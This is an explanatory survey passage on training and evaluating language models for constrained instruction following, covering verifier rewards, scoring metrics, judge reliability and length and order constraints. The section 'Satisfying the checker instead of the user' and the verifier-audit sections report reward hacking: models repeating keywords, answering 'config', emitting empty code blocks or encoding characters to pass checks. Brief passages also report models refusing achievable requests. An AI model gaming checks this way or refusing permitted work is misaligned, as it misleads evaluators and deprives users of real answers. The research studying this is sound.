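Reinforcement learning only works here if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. *VerIF (2025)* tested two models on IFEval, the benchmark built from Zhou and colleagues' 25 types of checkable instruction. The share of prompts with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts was more than 20% higher than the success rate of a single attempt, so the models produced occasional correct answers that reinforcement learning could build on.

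In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training carries over to new kinds of constraint. They wrote 29 more types for training and 58 for testing, each with a verifier. The test types form the IFBench benchmark, whose 300 prompts combine them with requests people had sent to a chatbot. One type requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

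One training method takes requests from a public dataset and adds up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid impossible combinations. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints that the answer meets. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run took about a day on eight GPUs. The data is easy to produce because nobody has to write example answers. In *Rufus-Air (2026)*, a training recipe, a larger model expands handwritten instructions into 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, and also writes a Python function to check every constraint.

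### Constraint types absent from training

Pyatkin and colleagues' main results are for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first two rows cover whole benchmarks, and the others cover constraint types within IFBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (new types) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| – counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| – format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
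| – words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| – sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Training clearly transfers to new constraint types, but the model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts. The new types also partly overlap with the training types. The researchers designed the training types to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt, and IFBench tests the same skills with different instructions.

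Their other experiments suggest that variety in the training data helps. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The range of values in the constraints also mattered. When the sentence limits in training ran only from 20 to 40, for example, the model did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on the range used in the test. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the exact range, and often better. Leaving out all the length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while leaving out those on capital letters hardly affected them.

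Models that reasoned in writing before answering transferred best. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, reached 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for Tülu 3, which is built on the same base model. The reasoning models were allowed about five times as many tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The same verifiers can select pairs of good and bad answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the good answer in each pair. With identical prompts and the same starting model, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, so most of GRPO's advantage was on constraint types the models had been trained on.

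### Rewarding partial success

When a prompt has many constraints, few answers meet them all, and the reward has to rank the failures. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, use the share of constraints met. They built 30,000 training examples with 19 types of constraint, extracted from existing answers so that each one is achievable. Programs check the hard constraints and a language model judges soft attributes such as tone. (*STAIF (2026)* separates the two, using preference training for soft requirements and verifiers for hard ones.)

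Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned models on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning added little on their own test. At the hardest level, the share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 4.5% to 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.5% to 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Judging by the scores, each level has about 200 prompts, so these gains amount to four or five prompts. One level down, Qwen's score fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning helped more on FollowBench, an outside benchmark, where the two models gained 4.7 and 3.6 points.

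The six-word rule shows what can go wrong with partial credit. Suppose the model writes three answers and none satisfies the whole rule:

| Answer | Six words | No "cat" | "Dog" then "ball" | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old man threw it away | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| The dog and cat chased a red ball | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| The cat slept on the mat | yes | no | no | 1/3 |

If the reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, all three answers get 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is instead the share of constraints met, the average is 4/9. The second answer scores below that, so training discourages it, even though it is the only one with "dog" and "ball" in the right order.

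Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid this by using only comparisons that involve no trade-off. One answer beats another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Here the first answer beats the third, and the second is not comparable with either. Training then raises the probability of ranking the first above the third:

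P(first above third) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₃)), with s = β log(P_now / P_before)

P_now and P_before are the answer's probabilities under the current model and the original model, and β is a setting. The second answer drops out of the formula, so training on this group neither rewards nor penalises it.

Yamashita and colleagues tested the idea on a small programming task with 60 separate checks. When the reward was the share of checks passed, programs at one point in training passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. A high average can therefore hide a constraint that the model almost never meets. With the new method, the chance of passing that check was 99.3%. They also report that more answers met every requirement in instruction following.

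Tied scores are a problem for GRPO even with partial credit, because a few constraints allow only a few different scores. *MDP-GRPO (2026)* samples each group at several temperatures to make the answers more varied, and changes how the advantage is calculated. The gains were largest on complex instructions, but the tests covered only models with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

### Satisfying the checker instead of the user

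A verifier that checks only the constraint gives full marks to an answer that meets the constraint but ignores the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The prompt is a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer must have at least 972 words and include certain keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeats the keywords over and over and never addresses the prices.

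Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how common this is. They trained five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Pyatkin and colleagues' data. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code that used no word more than five times. The original model explained the code and satisfied the constraint, while the trained model satisfied it by answering "config".

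Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training, so the unavoidable loss from awkward constraints explains little of the drop. Constraints about words had both the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality, which casts some doubt on the jump from 7.0% to 48.1% for that type in the Tülu 3 results. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in all three pairs of released OLMo 3 models they compared, where the version with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers.

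A sensible answer would stay far more likely than "config" under the conditional distribution, but a verifier gives every valid text the same reward. Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, therefore also uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to the answer when given the request without its constraints. The limits, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, come from two of the original model's own answers, the first written with the constraints and the second without them.

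| Value of ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | share of constraints met |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if any are met |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The upper limit is necessary because the most probable texts are repetitive. When the researchers simply rewarded probability, one model's answers more than tripled in length and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both limits, average quality across the five set-ups was 4.59, slightly higher than before training, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%.

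Pyatkin and colleagues had tried a different remedy, a second model that scores answer quality. Constraint training had cut Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding the second model raised it to 31.6 but lowered IFBench accuracy from 44.6% to 30%. In both studies, protecting answer quality removed more than half of the gain on new constraint types. A better remedy might keep more of it, but the headline gains from verifier rewards clearly overstate how much better these models became at doing what users ask.

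### What each approach requires

| | NRETM | Verifier rewards | Enforcement in decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Texts that satisfy the formulas | Prompts and verifiers | None for masking or beam search; Ctrl-G needs samples from the model |
| Access | Parameters and internal structure | Parameters, during training | Next-token distribution, for every output |
| Extra computation per output | About double | None, unless the model reasons first | Almost none for a fast mask; about 80 times for grid beam search |
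| Guarantee | No | No | Possible |

In one test, T5-Base took 1.05 minutes to write all the CommonGen sentences on its own, 2.27 minutes with NRETM and 84 minutes with grid beam search. The amount of training data used with verifier rewards varies widely, and *IFDECORATOR (2025)* used only 3,625 prompts.

Direct comparisons between training and methods applied at generation time are rare. Guo and colleagues compare their fine-tuned Llama with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plus a procedure that checks and repairs its answers. The fine-tuned model met all the program-checked constraints in 12.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the model with repairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without repairs averaged 11.4% on the same test, so most of the gap comes from the repair procedure lowering the model's score.

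Training by the provider is the only one of these approaches that helps someone using a chat window. Developers with access to the next-token distribution can combine training with enforcement. If training raises the chance of a valid answer from 25% to 45%, rejection sampling needs about 2.2 attempts on average instead of four. Training also makes a mask less likely to force a sentence like "The old man threw dog ball".

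## Scoring whether constraints were met

A verifier returns a yes or no for each constraint on each output. The method for combining thousands of these results into one score can determine which of two models looks better.

### The basic rates

Suppose there are N outputs and output i has kᵢ constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if output i meets its constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are:

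per-constraint satisfaction rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ kᵢ

joint satisfaction rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The symbol Π means "multiply", so the product is 1 only if the output meets every one of its constraints. Benchmarks use different names for these rates:

| Benchmark | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| FollowBench | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
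| COLLIE | – | success rate |
| CommonGen | coverage | – |

FollowBench's soft rate differs slightly from the formula. It takes the share of constraints that each output meets, then averages those shares. If one output meets its only constraint and another meets one of five, pooling the constraints gives 2/6, or 33%, while averaging the shares gives (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 60%. Concept coverage also averages shares:

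coverage = (1/N) × Σᵢ (required concepts found in output i / concepts required of output i)

Papers on the same task can report different rates. On CommonGen, Lu and colleagues report coverage, while Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of sentences that contain all the concepts.

FollowBench adds constraints to a request one level at a time, up to five levels. Its "consistent satisfaction levels" measure, as Yoon and colleagues describe it, is the average number of consecutive levels at which a model meets every constraint. A model that succeeds at levels one, two and four scores 2, because the failure at level three ends the run.

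### Partial credit and near-misses

A program can also return a number between 0 and 1 for each constraint. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, introduces the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that reports such a score beside each pass or fail. A text of 48 words earns about 0.96 when the target is 50, which fits the formula:

partial credit = 1 − |n − t| / t

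where n is the number of words and t is the target. The text still fails, because the instruction asked for exactly 50 words. The difference can be large over many outputs. On a rule that no word may appear twice, the models averaged 78.6% in partial credit, but only 28.4% of their texts passed.

Partial credit helps with diagnosis. Vasileva interprets a large gap between the two scores as a sign that a model understands a rule but can't keep to it for a whole text. But the scale is arbitrary. If a ban on "pork" were scored by the share of words that are not "pork", a 500-word recipe that used the word once would score 99.8%, and a reader who can't eat pork still couldn't use it. A user who would accept 48 words can instead put the tolerance into the rule, for example by asking for 45 to 55 words, so that the score is again a yes or no.

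### Two models, opposite rankings

In this example, two models each write three sentences under the six-word rule, which has three constraints. The last column scores length with the formula above and each of the other two constraints as 1 or 0.

| Model and output | Six words | No "cat" | "Dog" then "ball" | All three | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The dog chased a big red ball | no | yes | yes | no | 0.94 |
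| A: The old dog slept all day | yes | yes | no | no | 0.67 |
| A: My dog dropped the ball | no | yes | yes | no | 0.94 |
| B: Our dog found a tennis ball | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| B: The cat hid the ball from the dog | no | no | no | no | 0.22 |
| B: A cat watched the birds outside | yes | no | no | no | 0.33 |

Model A meets six of its nine constraints and model B meets four, so A leads on the per-constraint rate, 67% to 44%. Partial credit widens A's lead to 85% against 52%. But B leads on the joint rate, 33% to 0%, because a third of its sentences are usable and none of A's are.

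Real models also rank differently on the two rates. In Vasileva's results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet met 49.4% of individual constraints and GPT-5.4 Pro met 35.6%, yet GPT-5.4 Pro had the higher joint rate, 23.2% against 17.3%. About half of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on achievable requests were refusals. A refusal usually breaks several constraints at once, which probably concentrated the model's broken constraints in fewer outputs.

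### From one constraint to many

If a model meets each of six constraints in 95% of its outputs, and failures are independent, it meets all six in about 74% of outputs (0.95⁶). Without independence, that rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no output has more than one failure, to 95%, if the failures always coincide.

Vasileva summarises how a model copes with longer lists by the smallest number of constraints at which its joint rate falls below half:

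k\* = the smallest k for which J(k) < 0.5

where J(k) is the joint rate on requests with k constraints. If the model met every constraint independently with the same probability p, J(k) would be pᵏ. The value of k\* would then be 7 for p = 90%, 14 for p = 95% and 69 for p = 99%. Small improvements in a rate that is already high therefore matter a great deal for long lists. The calculation assumes that p stays the same as the list grows, which a benchmark has to test.

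### Strict and loose checking

Zhou and colleagues check every IFEval response in two ways. Strict checking runs the verifier on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose checking also runs it on edited copies, and passes the response if any version passes:

loose(response, instruction) = true if strict(tₘ(response), instruction) is true for at least one m

There are three edits: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. Applying every combination of them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. Deleting the first line removes openings such as "Sure, here it is:", whose capital S would break an all-lowercase rule.

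The edits can also pass a response that breaks the constraint. If a request allows at most 50 words and the answer has 60, with 15 in its first line, loose checking passes it because removing that line leaves 45. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Under their definition, loose checking can also count a prompt with several instructions as fully satisfied when no single version of the answer satisfies them all, because each instruction can pass on a different version. Suppose an answer must have at least 60 words and no commas, and its only comma is in the first line. If the answer has 65 words with that line and 50 without it, the full text passes only the length rule and the shortened text passes only the comma rule, but loose checking counts both rules as met.

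Each model has four scores, because there are two rates and two ways of checking. GPT-4's IFEval responses from November 2023 scored 76.9% (joint, strict), 79.3% (joint, loose), 83.6% (per-constraint, strict) and 85.4% (per-constraint, loose). An "IFEval accuracy" given without the rate and the way of checking could be any of the four. Both settings are still used, for example to evaluate *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models. The IFBench results of Yoon and colleagues are joint rates with loose checking.

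### Programs and models as judges

A program that checks a hard constraint returns the same result every time, and anyone can read the code to see why. Evaluators now usually use a language model to judge soft attributes such as politeness, and questions such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check formatting, wording and syntax, and GPT-4o mini to judge meaning and business or legal requirements. It reports an agreement of 0.82 between GPT-4o mini and human annotators.

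*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges one constraint at a time. A small model answered 141 instructions containing 653 constraints, and people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met. Seven models, four of them run both with and without reasoning, then labelled the same answers and matched the human label between 77.0% and 85.8% of the time.

People had labelled 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the eleven set-ups were more accurate than that. F1 is a fairer measure because it is high for a label only if the judge finds most of its cases and rarely applies it wrongly. Averaged over the three labels, F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering "met". The judges were weaker on violations than on met constraints, and weakest on partly met constraints,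 which they labelled as met more often than as partly met. Their scores will therefore tend to be too generous.

*SEQUOR* (2026) uses 500 constraints and reports each judge's accuracy separately on answers known to satisfy them and answers known to violate them. This keeps high accuracy on the more common label from hiding errors on the rarer one.

Judges are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues put the same question to each judge five times with random sampling. The most consistent judge changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of constraints, and the least consistent, a model with 3 billion parameters, did so on 35.4%. With randomness switched off, rearranging the judge's prompt changed 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts. Rewording or reordering the answer changed 3.6% to 7.5%, although people had confirmed that these edits made no difference to the labels.

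A judge's errors also compound across constraints. If a judge is right 85% of the time on each constraint and its errors are independent, it gets all six verdicts right on only 38% of outputs with six constraints. Vasileva avoided model judges, arguing that they struggle most with long lists of constraints, where the tested models also fail most. But Lee and colleagues found that, for most judges, repeated verdicts varied most on instructions with two constraints and less on longer lists. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts on long lists are correct, but it suggests that the number of constraints is a poor guide to how hard an answer is to judge.

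### When a program passes the wrong text

Scoring by program is unreliable if the program defines success poorly. One rule in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation requires a fixed number of code blocks, which are passages marked to display as computer code. In 82.4% of the responses that passed this rule, the blocks were empty. The share ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

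The rule itself is partly to blame, because it requires only the blocks and can accompany a request for a short essay on an everyday topic, which gives the model no code to write. Vasileva's list of verifiers describes this check as requiring non-empty blocks, but the program accepted empty ones.

Another rule requires the sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards, such as 8, 5 and 8 words. In 19.4% of passing texts, the model repeated its own sentences to make the lengths match. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passing texts, and the Claude models did so in at most 8%. A few texts evaded the ban on repeated words by writing some characters as computer codes, so the program treated the same word as two different words.

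A developer can close each of these gaps by adding a condition, but someone has to read passing outputs to find them, because an audit of failures alone would miss them.

### When a program fails the right text

Errors in the other direction are also common. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures from an earlier version of the benchmark with 30 rules, and identified 5,733 of them, about one in ten, as questionable. These were the most frequent causes:

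| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added notes | 3,721 | "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'" breaks the ban on "j" |
| Formatting marks | 892 | The program reads the asterisk before a bold letter as the sentence's first character |
| Code blocks | 503 | Full stops inside the code count as ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | "1. First item." counts as two sentences |
| Puzzles with several solutions | 234 | The program accepts only one of them |

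Such errors don't affect all models equally. Notes alone caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the banned-letter rule. Whether the note should count depends on who receives the text. A person can ignore it, but a program that prints the whole output on a label will print the "j" too.

The prompts in the current benchmark include an instruction to put the final text between answer tags, and the program scores only the text inside them. If the tags are missing, the program scores the entire response, including any reasoning the model wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its responses.

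A later check of the 36-rule version found that the JSON parser had wrongly failed 1,051 answers to logic puzzles. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on those puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed this fault before the final analysis. A fault in reading ordered lists remains and accounted for about 27% of the failures sampled for that rule.

Many scoring disputes depend on where words and sentences begin and end. The benchmark's prompts define a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. Sentences are harder to define. The benchmark's program splits the text wherever a space follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so it counts "Dr. Smith arrived." as two sentences. Yao and colleagues split their source documents with a tool from NLTK, a standard language-processing library. Two programs with different splitters can find different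 sentences in the same paragraph, which affects every rule that depends on sentences.

Most COLLIE tasks come from a real text that satisfies them, so a developer can test the verifier by running it on that text first. If the verifier rejects the text, either the verifier or the formula is wrong.

### Does a pass survive rewording?

A model may meet a constraint in one wording and miss it in another that means the same. When Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, they had a model rephrase the prompts and then edited them by hand, because a fixed phrasing would make it hard to tell whether a model could follow an instruction or only that phrasing of it. Varied phrasing makes the average score more representative, but it doesn't show whether a model that passed a particular prompt would also pass a reworded version, because each prompt is scored in only one wording.

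A direct test gives the model several wordings of each request and counts the request only if the model passes on all of them:

stable rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πᵥ Jᵢᵥ

where Jᵢᵥ is 1 if the output for wording v of request i meets every constraint. Suppose a model passes 80% of requests in each of three wordings. If it fails the same requests every time, the stable rate is 80%. If its failures never overlap, the stable rate is 40%. The ordinary joint rate is 80% in both cases.

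Such a test needs a baseline, because a model that samples at random may fail on a second attempt even with identical wording. The evaluator should also repeat the original prompt and count how many passes recur. Lee and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of rewording from that of random sampling in judges, and it would also work for the models that write the text.

Vasileva cites a 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues in which reordering the constraints changed performance by up to 25%. In her own data, with the order shuffled at random, a constraint's position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether models met it. These findings can both be true, because certain arrangements, such as putting the hardest constraint first, may affect performance even if being first or last makes no difference on average.

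### What quality scores miss

Yoon and colleagues report an extreme case of an answer that met its constraint but was useless. Without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation, which three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When also required to include exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier gave this answer full marks, but the judges' average rating fell to 2.00. An explanation containing exactly five numbers would also have met the constraint. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. Yet Artificial Analysis, a widely used testing firm, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

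A satisfaction rate therefore needs a quality score beside it, but every available one has gaps. BLEU and CIDEr compare the output with reference texts, so they are of little use for an open request that has none. They can also prefer the wrong answer when references exist. Suppose the reference for the six-word rule is "The dog chased a red ball":

| Output | Satisfies the rule | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
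| My dog fetched her tennis ball | yes | 0 |
| The dog chased a red cat | no | 76 |

The first sentence is good, but it shares no two consecutive words with the reference, so the standard formula gives it zero. The second differs from the reference by only one word, but that word is banned. CIDEr has the same basic limitation.

Human raters can recognise a good sentence even when it doesn't resemble any reference, but they are slow and expensive, and their ratings don't measure compliance unless they know the rule. The raters in Zhang and colleagues' writing-assistant test didn't know it, so a passage twice the permitted length could still earn a 5.

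Model judges are cheaper but biased. To prevent a judge from favouring whichever answer comes first, Yoon and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a win only if the same answer won twice. Their rating prompt also includes depth and creativity as criteria, so a short answer may lose points even when the user demanded brevity. Some of the measured loss in quality may therefore come from the constraint and not from the model.

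### Counting only text that is both good and compliant

Separate averages for compliance and quality can't show how often one text has both. The overall rate that Zhang and colleagues used to compare Ctrl-G with GPT-4 does:

overall = (1/N) × Σᵢ Φ(yᵢ) × [qᵢ > 3]

Here Φ(yᵢ) is 1 if output i satisfies the constraints, qᵢ is its human rating, and the bracket is 1 if that rating is above 3. When GPT-3.5 had to insert a passage into a story, it met the constraints 29% of the time, but only 2% of its passages both met them and were rated above 3. The overall rate also excludes fluent passages that violate the constraints.

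A passage rated 3.1 counts as much as one rated 5, so a stricter cut-off could change the ranking. *Jais 2* sets a lower standard, giving zero to any response that is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows. That would exclude a list of keywords repeated over and over, but a short, coherent answer that avoids the question could still pass.

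## How well models obey one constraint when only asked

Without enforcement, a model's compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule. A model asked for a paragraph in which every sentence begins with "soft" will very likely comply, but it often fails when asked for two sentences that end in "math" and "rock". Ashok and Póczos found that prompted models still fell short of human writers on structural tasks. Their ConGenBench collection, with 17 task datasets and 18 constraint datasets, can't show much about why, because nearly all its constraints are soft attributes such as sentiment, formality and urgency.

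Benchmarks that test hard rules are more informative. The newest models tested below are GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, so the figures predate the models released in autumn 2026.

### Beginnings and endings

Yao and colleagues gave the COLLIE tasks to five models in July 2023. GPT-4 did best but met only 50.9% of the constraints. It succeeded every time when each sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when a sentence had to end with one. Most of the other models could also handle beginnings, but none did well on endings. All five struggled with words at arbitrary positions, as in a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words must be "soft", "beach" and "math". When the researchers told GPT-4 which constraints it had missed and let it try again, the share it met overall levelled off at 66%.

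Yao and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, but a likely reason is that models write from left to right. To begin a sentence with "soft", a model copies the word from the prompt and continues with whatever follows naturally. To end one with "math", it has to write a sentence in which "math" fits as the last word, and then stop. The probability of doing so is a sum over everything that could come first:

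P(ends in "math") = Σ over openings x of P(x) × P("math", then end | x)

Few openings make "math" a natural last word, so the sum is small unless the model chooses its early words to lead to that ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned an ending in the "rabbit" example from the first section, but it could pick any rhyme there, whereas here the user specifies the word.

The COLLIE tasks don't isolate the effect of position, because the rules about how sentences end also fix how many sentences or paragraphs to write, while the rule about how they begin doesn't. Vasileva's 2026 tests allow a closer comparison, because both of her rules fix the number of sentences. Endings were still much harder for the 15 models she tested, which spelled a hidden word with the first letters of their sentences 99% of the time, but with the first letters of each sentence's last word only 39% of the time.

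Nesting makes constraints even harder to obey. In *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025), each rule consists of a path to a piece of text, a comparison and a value. A path might lead to the third paragraph, then its second sentence, then that sentence's first word. The benchmark has 2,475 instructions in English and Chinese, some with several rules. OpenAI's o3 satisfied 70.2% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.9%, Claude Opus 4 37.0% and GPT-4o 27.8%. On the hardest instructions, o3's score fell to 49.8%. For the two models the researchers examined in detail, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, an extra level of nesting usually reduced accuracy more than an extra shallow rule did.

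Ren and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason do consistently better. The highest scores fit this conclusion, but the results for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning do not. At 32 billion parameters, the DeepSeek model scored 24.2% and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model scored 25.5%.

### Length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for texts of ten different lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192. They measured English texts in words and Chinese texts in characters. For each length, they tested "exactly", "at most" and "at least". The score for "exactly" depends on the relative error, d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length:

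score = 100 × e^(5d) if the text is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) otherwise

A text that is 10% too short scores 61 and one that is 10% too long scores 82, on the grounds that a user can delete surplus text. These are averages over all ten lengths:

| Model | Average error, "exactly" | Score, "exactly" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
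| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The other 21 models all scored below 60 on "exactly". Scores also fell as the target grew. The best model, o3-mini, stayed above 80 for targets up to 128 and above 70 up to 2,048, but no model consistently exceeded 40 at targets of 4,096 or more. At 8,192, models refused, stopped early or otherwise avoided the task in more than 10% of cases on average.

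LIFEBench gives partial credit, so a text one word short of a 1,000-word target still scores 99.5. Models produce the exact length much less often than one would expect from these scores. In the countdown test described in the first section, GPT-4.1 almost never did so when simply asked.

Newer models still miss length targets by a noticeable margin. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* reports average length errors of 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5 mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures include retries, averaging about two attempts per text.

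The same three models did much worse on reading difficulty, hitting the requested band for only 21% to 32% of passages. Their text was about two or three school grades too easy at the two easiest levels, and roughly nine to twelve grades too hard at the two hardest.

### Characters, words and sentences

How well models meet a length requirement depends heavily on the unit being counted. The models Vasileva tested always wrote the requested number of sentences when that was the only rule, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.0% on exact character counts. In COLLIE, writing a sentence with an exact number of characters was also among the hardest tasks.

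Character counts are harder to meet partly because the numbers are larger. A paragraph might have six sentences, 80 words and 500 characters, so counting characters leaves more room for error. Strictness also matters. Yao and colleagues found exact counts harder than ranges, and ranges much harder than a single upper or lower limit. For example, most models could produce a word of at least 15 letters, because any longer word also qualifies.

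Nearly all the models in LIFEBench did worse on Chinese texts, which they tended to make too long. The unit of length changed along with the language, so these results don't show how much the unit itself matters.

### Why models miscount

One explanation is that a model receives each token as a single item, so it has to learn the token's spelling from other text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes frequent failures on tasks that depend on individual letters instead of whole tokens. This helps explain why models do so badly at character counts, but they miss word counts too, and Vasileva's models picked sentences with the right first letters despite receiving text as tokens.

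Another is that the model has to keep count itself. A decoding program can add one to a counter after every word, whereas a model has to work out from the text so far how much it has written. Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in the first section, shows that a model can learn to do this within a line of fixed width. That count restarts at each line break, so it stays fairly small, and the finding doesn't show that a model can count accurately over thousands of words.

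Direct tests suggest that models often can't tell how long their own output is. In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues had each model end its text with a word count. In the examples they present, models exceeded short targets and undercounted their words, but fell short of long targets and overcounted. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length, so it was probably repeating the target instead of counting. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that their length estimates got worse as the text grew. Llama-3.1-8B estimated word counts better than token counts, and it obeyed word limits better than token limits.

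A third explanation is that the model has to plan its ending. Even if it counts perfectly, it must finish its last sentence at word 50, which may mean choosing a shorter phrase at word 40. For length, though, planning seems to be a smaller problem than counting, since GPT-4.1 hit the exact length nearly every time when it wrote a countdown.

Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering and found that it drafted an answer, counted the words and revised the draft if the total was wrong. This partly solved the word-count problem for short texts but still failed for long ones, where writing out the count takes more text than the answer itself.

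### Order

CommonGen lets a model use the given concepts in any order. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025), by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, requires a specific order. It puts each of 192 sets of four concepts into all 24 possible orders and uses six prompt templates, for a total of 27,648 requests. A model that wrote the same sentence for all 24 orders would usually satisfy one of them and score about 4%.

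The table shows four of the 36 models. The second column gives the results for prompts without the words "in the specified order". The last column gives the share of sentences that differed from one another for prompts with those words.

| Model | Correct order, not requested | Correct order, requested | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | 74.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% | 66.8% | 94.7% |
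| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 53.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.9% | 34.1% | 76.2% |

The large models clearly respond to the instruction, but even the best of the 36, Llama 3.1 405B, broke it a quarter of the time. Sometimes models left out a concept. Given "number", "wear", "shirt" and "run", Llama 3.1 405B wrote about a large number on the back of a shirt and never used "wear". Other times, models rearranged the concepts into a familiar order. With one prompt template, Gemma 2 2B responded to all 24 orders of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water" with "The dog jumped off the dock into the water."

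Writing different sentences is necessary but not sufficient for following every requested order. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest share of different sentences, 98.8%, but followed the requested order only 19.7% of the time.

Some word orders suit English better than others. Averaged over the 36 models, the success rate was 47% for sets in the order verb, noun, verb, noun and 27% for sets in the order noun, noun, verb, verb. The first order fits a sentence about two actions in a row, such as throwing a ball and catching a frisbee.

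Sakai and colleagues also tried adding one ideal example to the prompt. The example raised Llama 3.1 405B's score to 87.8% but lowered GPT-3.5's to 24.3%, and most of the smaller models also did worse. Reasoning may help more reliably, since o1 met nearly every constraint in the similar test by Collura and colleagues. That test may have been easier, though, because GPT-4o also did much better on it than on Sakai's.

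### Banned words, letters and categories

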